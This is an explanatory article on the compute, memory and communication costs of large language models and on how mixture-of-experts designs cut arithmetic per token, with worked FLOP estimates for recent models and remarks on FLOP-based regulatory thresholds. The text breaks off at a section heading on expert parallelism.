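# Sparse and communication-efficient AI architectures, and what cheaper capability means for compute-based oversight

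## What a large model costs to train and run

Sparse and communication-efficient architectures let AI models reach a given level of ability with less arithmetic, less movement of data, or both. Most work on them concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, because few other AI systems cost as much to train and run. They include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word; sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the text before it; networks that keep only a small share of their connections; and neuromorphic chips, which, like the brain, work only when a signal arrives. These designs also matter for public policy because several laws treat the amount of arithmetic used in training as a sign that a model may be dangerous, and designs that need less arithmetic may make that sign less reliable.

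What any of these designs saves depends on what an ordinary model costs, and that takes some explaining.

### What is inside the model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, which the developer sets by training. The input is text cut into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion.

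Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identical layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps.

Attention comes first and brings in information from other tokens. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It stretches the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back. With the usual proportions, the feed-forward network holds about three quarters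 of a layer's parameters and attention holds the rest.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program slightly adjusts every parameter to make the token that actually follows more likely.

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which is the average, over text the model has not seen, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these two models would have perplexities of 2 and 10. Researchers at OpenAI found in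 2020 that loss falls along a smooth power-law curve as parameters, training text and compute grow, so developers could plan ever larger runs with some confidence about the result.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve problems. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader (a person, another model, or an automatic check such as a software test) scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model has to write the attempts before it can learn from them, much of this stage uses computing resources in the same way as ordinary use.

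Ordinary use is called inference, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next step. The system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Decode has grown in importance because reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that no GPU (the type of processor most AI runs on) or Google TPU had yet been designed solely for this kind of work.

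### Counting the operations

Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so the operations are easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. When a token's vector passes through a matrix, each parameter in the matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

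Training adds a backward pass, which costs twice as much again. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives this from the chain rule of calculus. For each matrix the training program needs to know how the loss would change if the matrix changed, since that is what it uses for the update. It also needs to know how the loss would change if the matrix's input changed, since the layer below needs that for its own update. Each of these takes one more matrix multiplication of the original size. So the total is 2 + 2 + 2:

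training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the same figure. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on the same amount of text and took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much, because it has about nine times as many parameters.

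The rule leaves out only the multiplication of queries with keys, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. For texts of T tokens and vectors of length D, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this computation to all the rest as T/(8D). With D around 8,000, it exceeds the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens, so the omission hardly matters when training on shorter texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule still works if you count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token.

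Outsiders often don't know a model's parameter count or the number of tokens used to train it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a public database of notable models, describes another way to estimate training compute, which is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. For ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI, the developers reported 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which can do 125 trillion FLOP a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, and guessing the utilisation adds little error compared with not knowing the hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of the chips and the duration, so it is classed as "speculative", with a 90% interval that extends a factor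 of 31 in either direction.

The same method can be used in reverse to estimate training time. NVIDIA's B200, a chip from 2024, peaks at about 2,250 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, a single B200 would take 25 years to train Llama 3 8B, and a thousand of them would take about nine days.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. For Rubin, its newest chip, NVIDIA gives 4 quadrillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 35 quadrillion in its own 4-bit training format. Epoch AI counts every FLOP equally, whatever the precision, so the same chip running for the same time could be credited with almost nine times as much compute in the 4-bit format.

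### Why chips sit idle

Because a chip can only multiply numbers that have already reached it, even well-run training leaves half or more of the chip's peak throughput unused, and decode can leave far more unused.

When Llama 3 8B runs on a B200 and writes an answer for one user, each token needs 2 FLOP per parameter, or 16 billion FLOP, which the chip could finish in 7 microseconds. But the weights take up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the chip has to read all of them from memory outside the processor for every token. The B200 reads that memory at 8 terabytes a second, so this takes 2 milliseconds, about 280 times as long as the arithmetic. The processor is therefore busy for about a third of one per cent of the time.

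Serving many users together helps, since one fetch of the weights then does for all of them, but the gain is limited because each user has a separate KV cache that must also be read. With 4,000 tokens of text per user, Llama 3 8B's cache is 537 MB. If 280 people share the chip, the arithmetic should in principle take as long as fetching the weights, but the caches total 150 GB, and reading them adds 19 milliseconds to every step. The chip is still idle around nine tenths of the time.

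Engineers describe this with the roofline model, in which a chip's actual speed is the smaller of its peak speed and the product of its memory bandwidth and the operations it performs per byte read. On a B200 the two are equal at about 280 operations per byte. Training and prefill can exceed that ratio because they push thousands of tokens through each matrix at a time. How To Scale Your Model explains that as matrices grow, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their size and the data only with the square. Decode processes one token at a time, so it stays below that ratio and memory bandwidth limits its speed.

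The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been widening for a long time. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Part of the cause is geometry, as Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, a 2026 post on the blog of the company Doubleword. Arithmetic units fill a chip's area, but fast signals have to leave at its edge. Manufacturing equipment limits a single die to about 26 by 33 millimetres, so the memory interfaces and every other link have to share roughly 120 millimetres of edge.

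### From on-chip memory to the next rack

Data can come from several distances, and each step outwards offers more room and less speed.

On-chip memory (SRAM) is closest to the arithmetic, and is very fast and very small. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, has 164 kilobytes of it in each core and a 40-megabyte cache that all cores share. The next closest is off-chip high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor. A B200 has 192 GB of it. The memory of other chips is farther away. A B200 reaches it over NVLink, NVIDIA's short copper connection, within a rack, and over a conventional data-centre network such as InfiniBand between racks.

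The table gives bandwidth in terabytes per second for one chip, with both directions of a link added together. The A100's memory figures and most of the energy figures are those that *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses in a model of energy use that was checked against measurements on real chips. The B200's link speeds are those of a training cluster that *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes. Rubin's link speeds come from NVIDIA, and the A100's link speed and the energy of links between racks come from Finn. The last column compares the energy of moving one two-byte number with the energy of one 16-bit multiply-add, which is 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an A100.

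| Source of the data | A100 | B200 | Rubin | Energy per byte (picojoules) | Equivalent in multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory inside a core | 14.8 | – | – | 13 | 18 |
| Cache shared by the cores | 4.3 | – | – | 38 | 54 |
| Off-chip memory (HBM) | 2.0 | 8 | 19.2 | 105 | 150 |
| Links within a server or rack | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 64 | 91 |
| Links between racks | – | 0.1 | 0.45 | 128–176 | 180–250 |

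Reading a number from off-chip memory takes about 150 times as much energy as computing with it. In their survey *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning*, Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026) put the ratio at roughly 200 for off-chip memory and 10 for on-chip memory. Patel and Singh put the off-chip ratio at about 1,000, but they compare an eight-byte read with a single operation and use figures for 45-nanometre-class chips, which are many generations old. The lower ratios are therefore a better guide to current hardware.

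Sending a byte over NVLink takes less energy than reading one from HBM, so the energy column does not rise steadily. That comparison is a little misleading, since the byte usually has to be read from one chip's memory and written to another's, and the link adds to the energy used for both. Newer copper links also use less energy than the A100's (Finn estimates about 4 picojoules per bit, half the A100's figure). Links that leave the rack use optics. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports that a conventional optical interface often draws 30 watts, and in large clusters a message may pass through several of them.

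Bandwidth is the more serious problem. A B200 can read its own memory 80 times faster than it can send data out of its rack. Reading the chip's full 192 GB from HBM takes 24 milliseconds. Sending the same data to a neighbour in the rack takes about a fifth of a second, and sending it to another rack takes nearly four seconds, during which the chip could have carried out some 8 quadrillion operations. On Rubin the factor is down to about 43. Hardware makers are working to narrow this gap, so any estimate of what a communication-saving design is worth depends on the chip generation assumed.

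Groq and Cerebras both tried to avoid off-chip memory altogether. Groq built a chip with 230 megabytes of SRAM that runs at 80 terabytes a second, ten times the speed of a B200's HBM. But according to Patel and Singh, serving one 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of those chips, in nine racks. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer and fits 44 GB of memory on it. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew both designs and that both companies had to add external memory. HBM is expensive too, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

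### Splitting a model over many chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, especially during training. Wojdyla, who works at the research organisation Open Athena, calculates the memory needed to train a model with 535 billion parameters. For each parameter, the chips must hold the weight (2 bytes), its gradient, or the direction in which to adjust it (2 bytes), a more precise master copy of the weight (4 bytes), and the running averages kept by the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights (8 bytes). That is 16 bytes per parameter and almost 8 TiB in all (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). One B200 chip has 185 GiB of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the training state.

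Training also uses memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing them would take 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model with vectors of length 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens. By comparison, a rack of 72 B200-class chips has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, according to NVIDIA. Developers usually store only some of the activations and recompute the others when needed, which saves memory but takes more FLOP.

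Engineers have several ways of dividing the work and usually combine them. Data parallelism gives every chip a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the training text, so the whole model must fit in each chip's memory. Fully sharded data parallelism also divides the weights, gradients and optimiser state among the chips, and each chip gathers a layer's weights over the network just before it needs them. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices so that several chips work on the same layer together. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, keeps each expert's weights in place and sends tokens to the chips that hold them.

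Each of these turns a memory problem into a communication problem. Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter run reached 21.5% utilisation, on racks with the fast links described above and after much engineering. That is well under the 30–50% Epoch AI considers typical. Communication is one reason, and Wojdyla also mentions padding (arithmetic on zeros that only fill out a block) and the efficiency of the low-level code.

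### Fewer operations, less movement, less energy

When a developer or a chip maker announces a design that is ten times more efficient, it is worth asking what there is ten times less of. Karfakis and colleagues use a formula for energy that helps to keep the possibilities apart:

energy = Σ (amount of each activity × energy per unit of that activity) + idle power × time

Training and running a large model involves performing FLOP and reading, writing and sending bytes. A model design can reduce the number of FLOP or bytes. New hardware can make each FLOP or byte cheaper without changing how many are needed.

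These savings often don't occur together. A mixture-of-experts model does far less arithmetic per token than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) of the same total size, but all its experts must still be held in memory, and tokens must be sent to them. Ma and Patterson therefore list such models among the things that make inference harder. Shrinking the KV cache barely changes the FLOP count but can make decoding much faster, because fewer bytes have to be moved. Co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light next to the switch chip, save energy but not operations or bytes. They carry the same traffic with as little as 9 watts per interface, while older interfaces often drew 30. Neuromorphic chips are also designed partly to save energy, by keeping memory beside the arithmetic.

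Running time is a poor guide to energy use. Karfakis and colleagues measured A100 jobs whose running times were within 10% of one another and found that their energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated text for very few users at once, and the hardware padded its small matrices with so many zeros that it carried out up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed. The padding did not noticeably lengthen the running time, because the chip was waiting for memory anyway, but it accounted for up to a fifth of the energy that the chip's activity used.

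Better hardware may also save little energy until people adjust the software to suit it. When the same group simulated doubling memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed without changing the software settings, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy per token. When they searched for new settings to match the upgrades, the savings reached 31%.

Compute thresholds count training FLOP, so they capture only savings in operations. A developer who halves the traffic between chips can finish the same run sooner or on cheaper hardware, but the run's FLOP count stays the same.

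## Mixture-of-experts models and the arithmetic they save

Feed-forward networks hold most of a dense transformer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these networks with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The experts share a structure but have different weights. A developer can therefore multiply a model's total parameters while barely changing the arithmetic per token. The largest open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, work this way.

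### One token's path through the layer

After attention, the token's vector x goes to the router, a matrix with one row for each expert. Multiplying a row by x produces a single number, and a function such as the sigmoid turns that number into a score s between 0 and 1. The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores, runs each of them on x, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, write the result as

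y = Σ πᵢ fᵢ(x), with πᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

where fᵢ is expert i, a small feed-forward network, and both sums run over the chosen experts only.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores for some token are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The layer runs the experts that scored 0.8 and 0.6 and weights their outputs by 0.57 and 0.43. It does no arithmetic for the other two. Many models also have one or two shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores.

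Every layer has its own router and experts, so each token is routed separately at every layer. The experts are less neatly specialized than their name suggests. Deng (2026) explains in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that their roles emerge during training, may overlap, and need not match labels such as "Python" or "history".

The router needs very little arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model from 2026, the router has one row of 7,168 numbers for each expert, while each expert has about 66 million parameters. Scoring all 384 experts in a layer takes about 4% as much arithmetic as running one of them.

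### Overloaded and idle experts

Without correction, a router soon sends most tokens to a few experts. Each token trains only the experts it is sent to, so an expert that gets slightly more tokens early on improves faster, gets higher scores from the router and receives even more tokens. The others barely improve and waste the memory they occupy.

Imbalance also slows the hardware, because the chip holding a popular expert has more work and the other chips must wait for it. Developers often cap the number of tokens an expert may take. A common cap is twice the expert's fair share, which leaves at least half of the reserved capacity unused, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slicing and Dicing*. Some tokens still exceed this cap, and they may go to the next best expert or skip the experts altogether. Marin, an open project run by Open Athena, dropped 3.4% of its token–expert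 assignments in its 535-billion-parameter run, according to Wojdyla. That probably does little harm, but Li and colleagues found that models that drop nothing do slightly and fairly consistently better.

The oldest remedy still in use is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that the developer adds to the ordinary training loss. Li and colleagues give a simple version:

balance loss = n × Σ Fᵢ Pᵢ

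Here n is the number of experts, Fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the share of the router's total probability assigned to it. With eight experts in perfect balance, both shares are 1/8 and the loss is 1. If the router sent every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss would be 8. The weight on this penalty is hard to set. If it is too small, the imbalance persists, and if it is too large, training sacrifices prediction quality to keep the experts evenly loaded.

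DeepSeek avoided most of this conflict by giving each expert a bias b, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it chooses experts but leaves out when it weights their outputs. After each training step, a fixed rule moves the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ − γ × sign(Fᵢ − 1/n)

At each training step, an overloaded expert's bias falls by γ and an underused expert's bias rises by γ. No gradient flows through the bias, so it doesn't interfere with training the rest of the model on its task. γ is usually 0.001, so moving an expert's bias by half of a 0-to-1 scale takes 500 steps.

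Su (2026) describes this rule's weaknesses in *MoE World Tour*. The right γ depends on the function that produces the scores, and some layers, particularly the earliest ones and those in very large models, may never settle. The bias is also the same for every text in a batch, so it can't correct the imbalance when nearly all of a single document's tokens go to a few experts. DeepSeek therefore kept a very small auxiliary loss for individual texts.

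Su's alternative, quantile balancing, starts from the balanced assignment that the other methods approach by small corrections. If a batch has m tokens and each needs k of n experts, perfect balance means that every expert receives exactly mk/n tokens. Su uses linear programming to derive the form of the balanced assignment with the highest total score. Each expert j has a handicap βⱼ, and each token goes to the k experts for which its score minus the handicap is highest.

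The method finds the handicaps by alternating between two steps. First, it sets each token's cutoff to the adjusted score of the expert that just missed selection. Then, for each expert, it subtracts each token's cutoff from that token's score for the expert, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and sets the handicap to the value at position mk/n + 1, so that exactly mk/n tokens have results above it. With 16 of 896 experts selected per token, that is 1.8% of tokens.

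In training, Su runs one round of this per step and chooses experts with the handicaps from the step before. Using the current step's handicaps could let later words in a text influence how the model routes earlier ones, which can't happen when the model is writing. Sorting millions of tokens for every expert would also be slow, so Su suggests averaging over smaller batches, and Marin groups the scores into histogram bins. The method has no γ to tune, and even the first layer balances quickly. Su found no significant advantage in layers where DeepSeek's rule already works.

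The method matters most for models with very many experts. In Li and colleagues' small test models, a γ of 0.001 could hurt quality in layers with 512 or more experts, although most other settings made little difference.

### History: from 1991 to DeepSeekMoE

Mixture-of-experts models are older than the transformer. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that set how much each counted for a given input. The aim was specialisation, and the method saved no arithmetic because every network ran on every input.

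Mixture-of-experts models began to save arithmetic in 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed large sets of experts inside recurrent language models, the kind that preceded transformers, and ran only the few that a router scored highest for each token. GShard, a Google translation system from 2020, applied the method to transformers with two experts per token. Google's Switch Transformer used one expert per token in 2021 and had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Later work favoured two experts per token. Li and colleagues found that choosing only one did worse than the trend in their other runs predicted, and suggested that the router can't learn to compare experts if each token updates only one row of its weights.

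Mixtral, a French open-weight model from the end of 2023, made the design widely known. Each layer had eight full-size experts and ran two for each token, so the model used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time. By Deng's account, running two experts took a quarter of the feed-forward arithmetic of running all eight, but twice that of Mistral 7B, a dense model with feed-forward networks of the same size.

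In 2024 DeepSeekMoE split the experts into smaller ones and added shared experts. If each of Mixtral's eight experts were cut into eight, a token could use 16 of the 64 smaller experts instead of two of the original eight, with the same amount of arithmetic. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight and about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 from 64, so the model can fit its processing to each token much more closely.

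### Three current designs

The flagship models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the largest model from Marin all use hundreds of small experts. The table also includes DeepSeek's smaller V4 model and A.X K2, a Korean model that SK Telecom describes in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek's figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Kimi K3's from the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), and Marin's from Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The last column applies the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

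| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts chosen per layer | Pretraining FLOP per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | 0.8 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% | 8 of 384 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
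| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | 2.0 × 10²³ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert consists of three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, or 66 million parameters. Together the experts hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model. Each token uses seven experts per layer, or 28 billion parameters across all layers. The other 21 billion active parameters belong to attention and other parts that every token needs, so removing the experts entirely would cut the FLOP per token by only a little more than half. DeepSeek balances the experts with biases and the small auxiliary loss. In the first three layers, it assigns experts by a fixed function of the token's identity instead of a learned router.

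Kimi K3 is the largest of the group. Its experts work on a compressed version of the token's vector, 3,584 numbers long according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Compressing the vector reduces traffic between chips and lets the experts have about half as many parameters as DeepSeek's. Moonshot balances the experts by Su's method. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) credits the new architecture, together with better data and training recipes, with about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of the previous model, Kimi K2. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the experts.

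K3 also shows that developers don't always use the design to do less arithmetic. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters but activates more than three times as many, so each token needs more than three times the arithmetic.

Marin's designers had 768 chips and a deadline in December 2026. Dial explains that they cared more about how much of the chips' speed they could use than about theoretical efficiency, and that they stayed close to designs they had already trained without trouble. Pretraining finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. Like K3, the model uses quantile balancing and two shared experts.

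Every model in the table has at least one shared expert, yet Li and colleagues found in their experiments that adding one never helped and often hurt. Their largest models had 300 million active parameters, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result may not hold at the larger scale.

### What DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters, the rule gives

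6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters, the total would have been about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much. On ten thousand B200 chips running at the 21.5% utilisation that Marin reached, training would have taken about two years instead of about 23 days. The rule gives totals close to those that developers report for their own models. Dial puts Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts runs at about 1 × 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the rule gives 0.96 × 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²³.

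Training V4-Pro took about one and a half times as much compute as Meta used to train the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, although V4-Pro has 23 times as many parameters. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute, which matters for laws based on FLOP counts.

The estimate leaves out several things:

- The rule omits query–key multiplication, which counts for more here because DeepSeek's training texts grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, though sparse attention held down the cost of the longer ones.
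- V4-Pro has an extra module that learns to predict further ahead than the next token.
- DeepSeek's chips recomputed some activations, and the rule counts each of them once.
- Training sometimes had to go back and repeat steps. The loss would jump suddenly, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Its remedy was to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the model, at the cost of about 20% more time while it was in use. DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump, and puts the overall cost as negligible.
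- Everything after pretraining is missing. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Trial runs and abandoned experiments are missing as well.

All of these increase the total, so 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is best read as a lower bound. The factor of 33 needs more caution because it compares V4-Pro with a dense model that nobody would build. A developer with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP who didn't use mixture-of-experts would train a much smaller dense model, and a fairer comparison would measure how much worse that model is than V4-Pro.

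### Sparse against dense at equal compute

Li and colleagues tested this with over 2,000 training runs. They held the arithmetic per token fixed by making the chosen experts together exactly the size of one ordinary feed-forward network, and varied the number of other experts. Their models had between 10 million and 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. With active parameters held constant, loss kept falling as they added experts, up to the largest ratio they tried, where the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used.

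Cutting a dense network into smaller pieces and running all of them made the results worse, so the gain comes from having more parameters to choose from, not from the splitting itself.

Mixture-of-experts models with 10 or 20 million active parameters consistently performed worse than dense ones, but from 50 million upwards even poorly configured mixtures often performed better. Li and colleagues suspected that the small models hadn't trained for long enough, so they trained them on 20 and 5 times more text, respectively. The results then came close to those of the 50-million-parameter models. The design seems to need a minimum amount of training before it outperforms a dense model, and large developers train far beyond that minimum.

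Sarkar and colleagues went further up in scale, to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and S the share of parameters that a token leaves unused. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by that of one expert, so a larger G means smaller experts. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Adding experts raises N, which lowers the first term, but it also raises S, which increases the third and fourth terms, so each extra expert helps less.

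For a model with 1 billion active parameters and experts a quarter of the usual width, the fitted constants give the following gains for each doubling of total parameters, with tokens and FLOP unchanged.

| Total parameters per active parameter | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.043 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.036 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.029 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.022 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.015 |

The last doubling brings about a third as much gain as the doubling from 2 to 4. Its gain is only about twice the formula's typical error (0.008) on the larger models that Sarkar and colleagues held back for testing, so the end of the curve is less certain than the beginning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 total parameters per active one and Kimi K3 has 27, so both are near the point where the gains become small.

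When only FLOP are counted, the formula always favours leaving more parameters unused. Sarkar and colleagues found that the best design sat at the edge of the range they had tested, 98.5% unused, at every compute budget. A limit appeared only when they included the hardware. Their example was a run of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP on four servers of B200 chips for five days, which needs about a tenth of the chips' peak speed. Beyond 96% unused, communication and other overheads kept the chips below even that speed. A less extreme design that did fit the hardware had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the one that looked best on FLOP alone. All five models in the table above leave between 95% and 97% unused, which is close to the limit in this example, but the example used a very small cluster and the agreement may be partly luck.

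By the formula, smaller experts are always better, but in the actual runs the loss stopped improving once experts were about a quarter of the usual width. Li and colleagues found that the best width shrinks as the model grows. At 50 million active parameters it was a quarter to a half of the full width, and at 300 million an eighth or less.

Marin has published two comparisons at larger scale, and neither is fully controlled. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, was 6.7 times faster to train in theory than the project's earlier dense recipe, and 3.6 times faster in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that Snowball, with 67 billion parameters and 2 billion active, beat Marin's older dense 32-billion-parameter model on the tests published with that model,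 using a tenth of the FLOP. Other parts of the recipe may have changed between these models, so the mixture-of-experts design may explain only part of the gains. The drop from 6.7 to 3.6 is probably the more useful result for estimating real savings, since it shows how much of a theoretical speedup can be lost on actual hardware.

The gain may also depend on fresh text. In a study of diffusion language models, Ni and colleagues also trained ordinary left-to-right models for comparison. On repeated data, the mixture-of-experts model did worst of the left-to-right models, worse than dense ones with the same FLOP count. Extra parameters seem to make it easier to memorise text a model has already seen, so the advantage could shrink if developers run short of new text.

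It is also unclear whether experts change how fast models improve with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling laws but not the exponents. In that case the loss curve shifts down once, and each further tenfold increase in compute improves the model about as much as it did before.

Performance in use is consistent with a real gain, but it can't isolate one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. At its release it came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), although all but one of the models compared activated more parameters. It was clearly weaker on expert-level science. Similarly, DeepSeek found that its V4-Flash model could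 match its larger V4-Pro on reasoning when given more time to think, but was weaker on factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. Perhaps much of the benefit of extra experts is room for knowledge.

### The memory that unused parameters still need

A parameter that a token doesn't use still has to be stored. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 in a format with about 4 bits per parameter, but the weights still take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is more than seven B200 chips can hold. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic per token as K3, but in the same format it would fit on one chip with about 140 GB to spare. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more connected chips, mainly so that they can communicate quickly.

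Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Marin's model grew from 360 to 535 billion parameters while its active parameters stayed at 23 billion. At the 16 bytes per parameter that Wojdyla calculated, the increase added 2.8 terabytes of training state. The larger model no longer fit on one rack under the original plan, so the team had to change how it divided the model among chips.

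Serving many users at once also removes much of the saving in memory traffic. For a single token, a chip reads only the chosen experts. But if 280 users share DeepSeek-V4-Pro and their tokens choose experts independently, about 99% of the experts in each layer will receive at least one token. The system then reads nearly all 1.6 trillion parameters at every step, though the arithmetic per token stays the same. Larger groups of users spread that reading over more tokens, so these models suit companies with a lot of traffic better than someone running one at home.

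*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted loss jointly to parameters, tokens and number of experts, and found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense models even under a fixed memory budget, where both have the same total number of parameters. The mixture does less arithmetic per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute. If the developer has that extra text, training on it can more than make up for using fewer parameters on each token.

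## Moving data between chips

Training Kimi K3 at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 45 terabytes of memory, which is more than three full racks of B200-class chips can hold. The experts a token needs are therefore usually on other chips, so either the token's data or the experts have to move between chips at every layer. A larger dense model also needs more chips, but it gives each chip more arithmetic, so communication stays a fairly steady share of the work. Adding experts requires more chips but adds no arithmetic, so communication takes up a larger share.

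Fully sharded data parallelism moves the weights to the tokens. Marin originally planned to use it for a 360-billion-parameter model. Wojdyla estimates that about 97% of that model's weights are in the experts. At two bytes per weight, each chip would have to gather about 700 GB of expert weights in each forward pass, which would take at least 0.8 seconds over the links inside a rack. Expert parallelism keeps the weights in place and moves the tokens to them.

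### Expert parallelism, step by step

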